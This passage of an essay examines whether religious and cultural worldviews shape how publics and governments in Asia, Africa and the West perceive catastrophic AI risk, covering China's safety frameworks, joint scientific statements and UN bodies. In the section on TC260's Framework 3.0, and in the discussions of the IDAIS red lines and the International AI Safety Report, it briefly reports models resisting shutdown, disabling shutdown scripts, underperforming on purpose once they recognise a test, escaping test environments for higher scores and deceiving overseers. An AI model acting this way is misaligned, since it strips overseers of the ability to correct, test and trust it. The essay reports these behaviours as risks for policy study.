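Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the idea that when individual readers worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. It is weaker evidence about governments, because ministers and summits have limited time, and time spent discussing extinction can't be spent on biased algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas, fund research and direct the attention of regulators.

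The results also don't show which feature of the catastrophic headlines had the effect, because these headlines describe a different danger from headlines about present harms and usually differ in tone too. If the apocalyptic tone caused the effect, it might not work on readers who did not grow up with stories of a last day. If people were reacting to the danger itself, the same information in plain language should worry readers anywhere.

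*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and the survey had no comparison group. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines whether humanlike descriptions of AI change what people think about it, including about loss of control. Warnings often describe a system as "wanting" or "deciding" something, and readers in some countries may take such words more literally than readers in others.

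The comparisons between Japan, China and the United States described above did not include warnings about catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi gave their warnings only to Americans and Britons. To test whether worldview changes how people respond to AI risk, researchers would need to give the same warnings to people from several traditions.

### An experiment that would test the claim

Six countries would be enough to separate the main explanations: the United States, the Philippines, Indonesia, India, China and Japan. Results from the Philippines would show whether apocalyptic warnings work through Christian teaching, and results from Indonesia would show whether they work through Abrahamic religion more generally.

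Within each country, the researchers would give each participant one of four short articles, chosen at random:

- **Final event.** AI systems escape human control, and the article describes this as the last chapter of human history.
- **Plain loss of control.** The events, the number of deaths and the estimated probability are the same, but the article reads like an accident report.
- **Practical safety.** Engineers find that a system ignores a command to stop, and the article explains how testing could catch such faults. It doesn't mention extinction.
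- **Comparison.** The article is about an ordinary use of AI and mentions no danger.

Comparing the first two articles would isolate the effect of apocalyptic imagery, because they state the same facts. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of mentioning catastrophe at all. Translators would need to check that "control" has similar connotations in each language, since a word that suggests government control in one country and an off switch in another would spoil the comparison between countries.

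Participants would answer questions about their beliefs some weeks before they read the articles, so that the questions did not influence their reading. The questions would cover cyclical time, the end of the world, spirits in objects and the place of humans in nature. The researchers would also record income, experience of AI and trust in government, because these could explain the same differences.

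After reading, participants would estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. They would also say whether their government should accept measures such as joint testing or a hotline for AI incidents, even if that meant giving something up. Finally, because it is easy to support a treaty in a questionnaire, they would divide a small bonus between themselves and a fund for testing AI systems.

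The sample would have to be large because the key quantity is a difference between differences, such as the extra effect of the final-event article in the United States minus its extra effect in Japan. If *n* people in each country read each article, the standard error of that quantity is √(4/*n*) standard deviations. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 784 people per article in each country, or nearly 19,000 people across four articles and six countries. Karpus and colleagues aimed for 100 people in each role, which was enough to detect only large differences.

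| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Both articles about catastrophe raise concern in some traditions but not others, and the measured beliefs account for much of the gap | Worldview affects how people perceive the risk |
| Plain loss of control raises concern everywhere, and only the final-event article divides the countries | The obstacle is imagery, which drafters can leave out |
| Each article has much the same effect in every country | Worldview makes little difference to how people respond to warnings |
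| Countries respond differently, but trust, income or experience of AI accounts for the gap | The differences have causes other than cosmology |

The questions about joint testing and the hotline would address whether such differences hinder agreement. If Indians and Americans gave very different probabilities of catastrophe but supported the same measures, their disagreement about the risk might matter little to a negotiator.

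Randomising the articles would show the effect of the wording, but participants' beliefs would not be randomised, so some other feature of their upbringing could explain the results. The researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people within a country, for example Christian and Buddhist South Koreans of similar age and education. They should also contact participants again after a month, because a warning whose effect fades within days is unlikely to change a country's policy. A smaller version with officials and engineers would be harder to organise, but more informative about the people who draft agreements.

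## Government documents: how Asian and African states write about catastrophic AI risk

Officials rarely take part in psychology experiments, but they publish a lot about AI. Their documents show whether a government appeals to its traditions when it writes about AI, and how far it will endorse the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. China has published the most on both.

### Safety, security and control

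*Anquan* (安全), the word in the titles of China's main documents on AI risk, means both safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. English-speaking engineers usually use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. A Chinese official can use *anquan* for both, and for threats to the Communist Party's rule as well. Which harms the Chinese state includes matters more than the double meaning, which is no sign of a different cosmology, since the German word *Sicherheit* has it too.

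The China Media Project, a research group, examined standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released in March 2025. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and to update the questions every month. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge three months earlier contributed to the standards. The group therefore doubts that "safety" in the pledge meant what Western readers took it to mean.

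The security services have similar priorities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk, summarised in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Chen began with political security, and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. Lee thinks the Chinese are weighing speed against control, rather than against safety as Americans do. Lee also questions whose control Xi Jinping means when he says that AI must stay under human control.

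Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a treaty promise to cooperate on "AI safety" might, in the Chinese text, also cover the suppression of political speech. Drafters can avoid this by naming a specific harm, such as an AI system ignoring a command to stop, which is a problem in either sense of the word. A ruling party that wants tight political control also has a strong reason of its own to avoid losing control of AI.

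### From ethical worry to technical fault

China's fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, has published a new version every September since 2024.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where loss of control appears | Last item under "ethical risks" | In a new governing principle, and at the top of an appendix on trustworthy AI | In the same principle, and in the preface, with related behaviour listed among the faults of models |
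| What might happen | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI improves itself faster than people can predict or control |
| Main response | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Humans keep the final decision, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with a separate scheme for AI agents |

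The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from China's TC260, lists discrimination and disruption of the social order before the possibility that AI could escape control. It proposes hardly anything to prevent such an escape. Its measures for ethical risks are filtering data, checking outputs for discrimination, and emergency controls. It discusses weapons at greater length, warning that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical ones.

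A year later, in version 2.0, the committee wrote more about both dangers. That version describes how extremists could use a model's search tools to extract weapons knowledge from it (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The committee also wrote that nobody could rule out a future in which AI was "vying with humanity for control" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said in a commentary on the CAC's website that the new version was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, along with national security and social stability.

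TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, models that performed badly on purpose once they recognised a test, and models that broke out of their test environment into real systems to get a better score. It lists such behaviour alongside hallucination and weak safeguards as a fault of current models. These examples are close to those that American developers give, and they support the argument that AI systems may learn unintended goals and resist correction.

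Chinese officials wrote this while their government was dismissing American calls to slow AI down. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published on the day version 3.0 came out, reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks Anthropic's researchers were warning about. A government can evidently reject a rival's proposal while accepting much of the rival's account of the danger.

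### How the Chinese texts name the danger

The committee's term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an ordinary word that also describes a car skidding off the road. Its term for catastrophic risk, *zainanxing fengxian* (灾难性风险), is a literal equivalent. In version 3.0, the committee calls for research into common norms for dealing with catastrophic risk.

"Existential risk" has no settled official translation in Chinese. Scholars use literal translations such as *shengcun fengxian*, "survival risk", while the committee refers to risks that endanger "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). In version 1.0 it promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the corresponding list in version 3.0 includes human survival and development. The phrase is close to the English definition of existential risk, but "development" is so common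 in Chinese politics that the drafters may not have meant anything so precise.

This vocabulary is closer to that of an accident report than a prophecy, with no mention of a last day or a new age. Even if Chinese readers found apocalyptic imagery strange, a Chinese committee still described the same danger in other words.

### How much the frameworks count for

None of the framework's three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and observe that political control of content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. They still take the framework seriously, partly because it seems to address a domestic audience. Officials have less reason to write for effect when their readers are Chinese engineers. The committee released version 2.0 at a national cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later, and it had started turning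 version 1.0 into technical standards within four months of that version's release.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark. Lawmakers have been more cautious. The article on AI that they added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 mostly commits the state to supporting research and improving oversight, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also reports that a senior legal scholar has proposed letting the central government pause AI systems that pose existential risks. In 2026 the government began writing rules for AI agents, which are meant to leave decisions with the user, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

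A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in 2026 that China's leaders had opened AI safety for discussion but "haven't made up their mind" about it. The documents fit that view, since the technical committee describes the danger in detail but the binding rules still deal mainly with other things.

Xi's own statements are short and fairly consistent. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the White House in September 2026 he called for AI to stay under human control. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that he called for cooperation on AI safety in November. China had already called for human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which it announced in 2023. Xi's statements commit him to little, since he has not said what China would give up to keep AI under human control.

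### A community with a shared future

Chinese diplomats often present AI governance as part of building a "community with a shared future for mankind" (*renlei mingyun gongtongti*). Hu Jintao used the phrase in 2012, Xi Jinping made it a central slogan of his foreign policy, and China added it to its constitution in 2018. *Mingyun* means fate or destiny, and earlier official translations used "community of common destiny". The phrase means that countries' fortunes depend on one another and isn't eschatological.

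Some commentators think it echoes *tianxia*, but its practical content is recent. In AI policy, it supports a larger role for the United Nations, an equal say for developing countries and opposition to American export controls. TC260 lists such controls as an AI risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, follows the same policy. Its 13 points include risk assessment and a widely recognised safety framework, but give much more space to infrastructure, data, standards and help for poorer countries. Chinese officials used the slogan in the plan mainly to argue for sharing the benefits of AI, though it would also suit a warning about catastrophe, since an AI system beyond anyone's control would threaten every country.

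### Confucius in the ethics documents

References to Chinese philosophy are easier to find in older documents on AI ethics. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) examines four, published between 2019 and 2022. An expert committee's *Ethical Norms* of 2021 call for "harmony", "self-reflection and self-discipline", and friendly relations between humans and computers. Di Toro connects these to Confucian teaching, in which harmony means reconciling differences without removing them. She also sees an implicit reference to Mencius in *xiangshan*, "towards goodness", a phrase in a 2019 report on ethical risks. Xinhua's announcement of version 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), still uses similar wording, describing the framework as people-centred and directed towards good.

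Di Toro also compares the texts with European ones. European Commission guidelines from 2019 give human beings a "moral status of primacy", while China's 2022 position paper calls only for AI to be "people-centered". The difference could reflect the non-anthropocentrism that Song finds in the classics. But whatever the drafters believed about humanity's place in the universe, the *Ethical Norms* make humans ultimately responsible, and TC260 wants them to keep the final decision.

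The Confucian words also have more recent political uses. Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, and "people-centred" was another of his slogans. An official who used either phrase in 2021 may have been repeating standard party language.

The party's own approach to planning may provide a more direct reason to think about catastrophe. "Bottom-line thinking", a phrase Xi often uses, means preparing for the worst case while working for a better one. The 2022 position paper asks governments to consider "worst-case scenarios". Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, where the party trains its officials, uses bottom-line thinking to argue that AI policy should guard against an "AI Chernobyl". Weng recommends safety thresholds, redundancy and planning for the worst. Someone could reach similar policies through bottom-line thinking without ever having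 heard of longtermism.

### Comparing Chinese and American documents

Reading a few prominent texts can exaggerate agreement or difference. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic comparison of 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They include laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own public.

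Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line in the original and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each covered. They called an overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence suggested different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
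|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

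The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities combines several results. China and the United States both worried about chemical and biological weapons, although TC260 removed them from a later draft of one standard. A Chinese state think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals as part of content security, a category that also included gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much AI would add to an attacker's abilities. Both approaches could lead a developer to block the same answer, but only the American approach would show whether a model made an attack easier than a search engine did. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but much more discussion of these risks in the United States.

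That last gap may since have closed or reversed. The documents predate all three versions of TC260's framework. Many of the American passages came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has rescinded, and Trump's officials have avoided the word "safety". A gap that can change this much in two years is unlikely to come from cosmology.

The grades are also partly a matter of judgment. Two researchers graded each overlap independently and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not formally measure how often they agreed. The sources were uneven too, with 13 Chinese company documents and only three American ones. The study is good evidence that the two countries had a common vocabulary for many AI risks, but not that they were equally worried about them, because two governments can describe a risk in the same words while ranking it very differently.

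### India's sutras and chakras

India's government has made the most visible use of traditional terms. It organised the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 around three *sutras* and seven *chakras*. *Sutra* means "thread" and, by extension, a short saying that students memorise, as in the *Yoga Sutras*. *Chakra* means "wheel" and refers both to the energy centres that yoga teachers locate in the body, often seven, and to the wheel on India's flag.

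The three sutras were People, Planet and Progress, which resemble the "people, planet, profit" that business writers used in the 1990s and the "people, planet and prosperity" of the United Nations' 2015 development goals. The seven chakras were working groups on subjects such as skills, science, economic growth, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI. Calling the sutras themes and the chakras committees would not have changed anyone's work. The summit's motto, which wishes welfare and happiness to all, has a better claim to be traditional because it adapts words that Buddhist scriptures attribute to the Buddha.

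The AI Governance Guidelines that India's technology ministry published in November 2025 contain another seven sutras, including "Trust is the Foundation" and "Innovation over Restraint". The drafters took them from a report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India. Under "Innovation over Restraint", they prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. India's hope for rapid growth is enough to explain that choice, without any appeal to Hindu philosophy.

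The guidelines list loss of control alongside malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. They present it chiefly as a threat to public order and safety, and recommend human oversight. They also call for India to assess risks from empirical evidence of harm in the country. This approach is sensible for fraud or biased lending, but it will tend to leave out catastrophes that have not happened yet. The omission comes from a rule about evidence that many Western regulators share. Neither the guidelines nor the summit's themes refer to the four ages of Hindu cosmology.

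### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is ordinary industrial legislation, even though Japan would be the most likely place for techno-animism to shape policy. The Act sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, requires the government to write a basic plan, and calls on companies to cooperate but sets no fines. The harms it names include crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

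Japan's cabinet adopted its first basic plan on AI in December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in, and responds to concern that Japanese people and companies were using the technology less than their competitors abroad. It also includes strengthening the country's AI Safety Institute. Neither text gives a prominent place to human extinction or to the idea that machines have spirits. The title of the government's 2019 statement of principles, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, would suit a European document equally well.

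Japan's plan gives economic reasons for wanting more AI, and those are enough to explain the policy. Nothing in the plan suggests that animism made the government relaxed about AI, although officials may have had animist upbringings that they did not mention in a statute.

### The African Union and UNESCO

African Union ministers endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy treats AI mainly as a means of development, and it raises concerns about systems trained on foreign data, lost jobs, disinformation, and harm to African languages, cultures and Indigenous knowledge. It calls for AI that reflects African values but says little about human extinction.

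Limited influence, as well as culture, may explain why an African AI strategy leaves out loss of control. Few organisations in Africa could train the most advanced models, so African governments have little power to stop one from escaping control. They can do more about a biased loan system, or about who owns the continent's data. An African minister might fully accept the argument that AI could escape control and still leave it out of a strategy meant to guide domestic spending. African countries would suffer from a global catastrophe like everyone else, so they have an interest in how others manage the risk.

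African and Asian states had a larger part in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which all 193 of the organisation's members adopted in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. Di Toro notes that the 24 experts who drafted it came from every continent and included members from Ghana, Cameroon, Rwanda, India, Japan and China. They warned against neglecting "local knowledge, cultural pluralism, value systems". One of the text's values is that every person belongs to a greater whole, which thrives when all its parts can thrive. This is close to ubuntu, and it is one of the more plausible cases of a non-Western tradition changing an international document.

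These states, however, accepted a firmly human-centred position on the status of machines. The *Recommendation* says that AI systems should not have legal personality and that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to them. Japan and India, where many people honour machines in rituals, adopted it with everyone else. The text was completed a year before ChatGPT, and extinction is not among its main concerns.

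### Does tradition shape these policies or decorate them?

One way to tell whether traditional words affect policy is to replace them with plain ones and see whether any measure changes. India's "sutras" could be called "principles" without changing any measure. Replacing "harmony" in the Chinese norms would change little, since the duties that follow it concern privacy, fairness and accountability.

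The timing of revisions is also evidence against the idea that old traditions drive the treatment of catastrophic risk. TC260 rewrote its account of loss of control twice in two years, each time in response to changes in the technology. In version 2.0 it cited advances in AI "beyond expectation", and in version 3.0 it cited the new abilities of agents.

If countries compete to define AI risk, as Dong Ting argues, they may choose a description that suits a policy they already have. Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a commentary from the same Tsinghua centre, gives three examples: the United States stresses the dangers of the most advanced models, which makes its own companies indispensable; Europe stresses ethics, where it has experience as a regulator; and China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges American dominance. This motive explains much of the diplomatic language.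 It is a weaker explanation for TC260's list of models that resisted shutdown, because the list does not embarrass anyone in particular and gives Chinese developers more work.

The most plausible case of tradition shaping a Chinese text concerns social order, not extinction. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, TC260 lists the risk that AI may change traditional views on employment, childbirth and education, and so disturb the social order. Few Western governments would call a change in people's views on having children an AI safety problem. This concern fits the importance Mencius gave to having descendants, but it also makes sense for a government that faces a falling birth rate and fears unrest. The document doesn't show how much either influenced it.

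Tradition could also influence officials without appearing in what they write. An official raised to value order might rank social unrest above a remote catastrophe and defend the ranking in purely technical language. Researchers would need drafts, minutes or interviews with the people who ranked the risks to detect this influence, because comparing published texts can't reveal it.

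## Joint statements and assessments by scientists and religious leaders

Scientists and religious leaders can sign statements in their own names, whereas officials write on behalf of a government. In recent years, people from different countries and faiths have repeatedly issued joint statements describing the dangers of AI. These statements show what wording the signatories were willing to accept, though the wording depends largely on who invited them.

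### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most useful case is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on a joint statement. It is a track-two dialogue, meaning the participants don't negotiate for their governments. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University started it in October 2023. The organiser, the Safe AI Forum, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research group FAR.AI's site.

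The totals below come from the lists of names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Its Venice list does not include Ya-Qin Zhang, who appears as a signatory on FAR.AI's page.

| Meeting | Signatories | At institutions in China | Wording of the gravest danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" |
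| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | advanced systems "may deceive humans and escape our control" |

The signatories at Ditchley warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. They wanted governments to register powerful models and to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line. They also asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

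Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is stronger. The English wording is that AI "may pose" an existential risk, but the Chinese uses *jiang* (将), "will". It also translates "existential risk" as *shengcunxing fengxian*, which is close to the literal translation that scholars use. The stronger wording may be a translator's choice, but nobody softened the warning for Chinese readers.

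The Beijing meeting produced the most specific proposal, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
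- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The lines on self-copying, power and deception overlap heavily with the technical argument about loss of control. They describe behaviour, so an inspector could look for it without deciding whether a machine has a mind or a spirit. Words such as "unduly" would still cause disputes. A company could also let its systems improve themselves very quickly without crossing the first line, if a person approved and assisted each round.

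The Beijing signatories compared the task with the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war, and used no religious imagery. On the second day they discussed existential risk with senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. This is weak evidence of agreement, because hosts are often polite, but nothing in the account suggests that the officials found the subject itself off-putting.

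IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), written in Venice six months later, dropped the word "existential" and mostly described institutions. The scientists proposed that national safety authorities agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies. Developers of the most capable models would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument that their design is safe. Independent researchers would work out how one state could verify another's claims. The scientists also called for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of spending on AI research, replacing the earlier demand for a third of research budgets. Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the statement was "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might arise.

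The drafters may have dropped "existential" because the Venice text had a new audience. The group presented it directly to policymakers, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson. This explanation is at least as likely as a wish to keep the support of their Chinese colleagues, who had already signed two statements that used the word. Confirming either reason would require seeing the drafts or asking the drafters.

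Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements treated the risks as largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai statement said that some existing systems could already undermine their makers' efforts to control them, and tended to do so. Concordia AI is a Beijing consultancy whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, so it isn't a neutral observer. The signatories asked for red lines that outsiders could verify. Two of the signatories were from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that helps write Chinese standards.

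The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the four founders were again among the signatories. This time the signatories wrote mainly about criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. They also said the United States and China have a particular duty to coordinate. Both governments want to keep such weapons from terrorists, whatever their views on superintelligence.

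The London text makes an unusually checkable forecast that non-state groups with minimal capacity will gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. But its English and Chinese versions differ on the stakes. The English refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference looks like a slip, but it matters because a shared risk assessment is supposed to give ministers the same estimate of how grave a harm would be, whichever language they read.

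### A shared profession

The people who sign these statements share much of their background as well as their opinions. Of the four Ditchley signatories at Chinese institutions, Yao earned doctorates at Harvard and the University of Illinois, Ya-Qin Zhang earned his at George Washington University, and Zhang Hongjiang earned his in Denmark. Both Zhangs later worked for Microsoft. The fourth, Zeng Yi, trained in Beijing. Six people signed all of the first four statements, and the other signatories include heads of AI companies, retired diplomats and staff of the Safe AI Forum itself.

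They are also less global than the series' name suggests. Singapore is the only Asian country besides China with an institution on the first four lists. Nobody signed from an institution in India, Japan, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

The dialogues show that Chinese scientists can accept a strong statement of the risk, so a Chinese upbringing doesn't rule this out, but they don't show how many would accept one. The Tsinghua and Peking University students surveyed in 2024, who ranked misaligned AI last among causes of extinction, might have refused to sign. It would help to know who declined the organisers' invitations and why. Objections to the picture of the future would be evidence that worldview matters, while fear of trouble with employers would not.

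Some of the same people supported other statements. Earlier in 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center lists Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng among the signatories. Zeng also endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which lists engineered pandemics alongside disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations. In his endorsement he asked for "unity of knowing and acting", a doctrine of the Ming-dynasty Confucian Wang Yangming, who taught that someone who fails to act on a truth doesn't really know it. The phrase gives a Confucian reason for keeping promises about AI, without changing the promises requested in the call.

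### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published the more drastic *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Human extinction appears only in the introduction, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security. Someone could therefore sign because they feared for their job or civil liberties.

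A wide range of people signed the call for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The number of signatures later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

That breadth is mostly Western. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names two Chinese scientists, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, and the Future of Life Institute also mentions Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. All three had already signed IDAIS statements. The total doesn't show how many signatories live in China, India or Nigeria, and a petition that spreads through English-language media would probably draw few signatures from those countries even if people everywhere agreed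 with it.

The religious leaders whom Hardin names are all Christians. Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim are American evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti is a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Their shared religion may not support the theory that the fear comes from Christianity, because their published reasons are about control. Moore objected to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", an objection that doesn't depend on Christian belief. The choice of leaders may also reflect access, since an American institute would find it easier to reach American evangelicals than Shinto priests.

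The condition of public support would be hard to apply internationally. The institute published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Hardin describes "a growing global consensus", but the poll covered only Americans. The statement does not specify whether American buy-in would be enough if Indonesians objected, or the reverse.

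### The International AI Safety Report

Unlike the signatories of an appeal, who already agree with it, contributors to a formal assessment have to deal with colleagues who disagree. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the first intergovernmental AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its lead writer, Stephen Clare, told China Daily that the original idea was "to build a shared evidence base", because governments had many questions and little agreement about the technical facts.

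More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and Kenya, nominated members of an advisory panel that commented on drafts. The writers had the final say over the content, so no government could veto it. They summarise research without recommending particular policies, and they describe disagreements among experts rather than averaging their views.

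Loss of control is a good example. According to the report, current systems lack the abilities this would take, but they are improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without help. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from the people testing them. The report describes a split among experts on how likely loss of control is. Some find it implausible, others think it likely, and a third group considers it improbable but so severe that it deserves attention.

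The report gives governments an agreed account of the dispute, which is about what machines will be able to do. It is not a complete shared risk assessment, because it contains no agreed estimate of probability. Its structure should also be easy for Chinese officials to accept. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the report's three categories of risk as misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, and China's own technical committee now lists resistance to shutdown among model faults.

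Scientists who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to measure the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk, alongside system evaluations and the prediction of wider effects on society.

The main refusal came from the West. China backed the 2026 report, but the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to.

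### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and a more political origin. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes members after an open call, taking account of geography and gender, and no more than two may share a nationality. The first panel has two American and two Chinese members, so neither country can dominate it by numbers, whereas China and the West together dominate the IDAIS lists. Other members come from countries that took no part in those dialogues, such as Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her journalism.

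In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The White House science adviser later made a similar complaint about authority over the talks with China. Paraguay is mostly Catholic, as are many of the countries that voted in favour.

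The panel must produce an annual summary of the evidence that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any. The Assembly asked for the first summary in time for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The consultations before that meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, while most other groups put safety first. This was the sharpest division in the consultations, and ministers' wish for data centres and trained engineers explains it well enough.

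Bengio sits on this panel too. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped to found IDAIS and signed the superintelligence statement, so agreement among these documents does not amount to four independent pieces of evidence about what the world's scientists think.

### Hiroshima and the Rome Call

Religious leaders are a better test of whether worldview matters, since their profession is teaching about humanity's place in the world. The *Rome Call for AI Ethics* began as a Catholic initiative in February 2020, when the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life signed it with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian minister. On 10 July 2024, leaders of Asian religions joined them in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants from thirteen nations.

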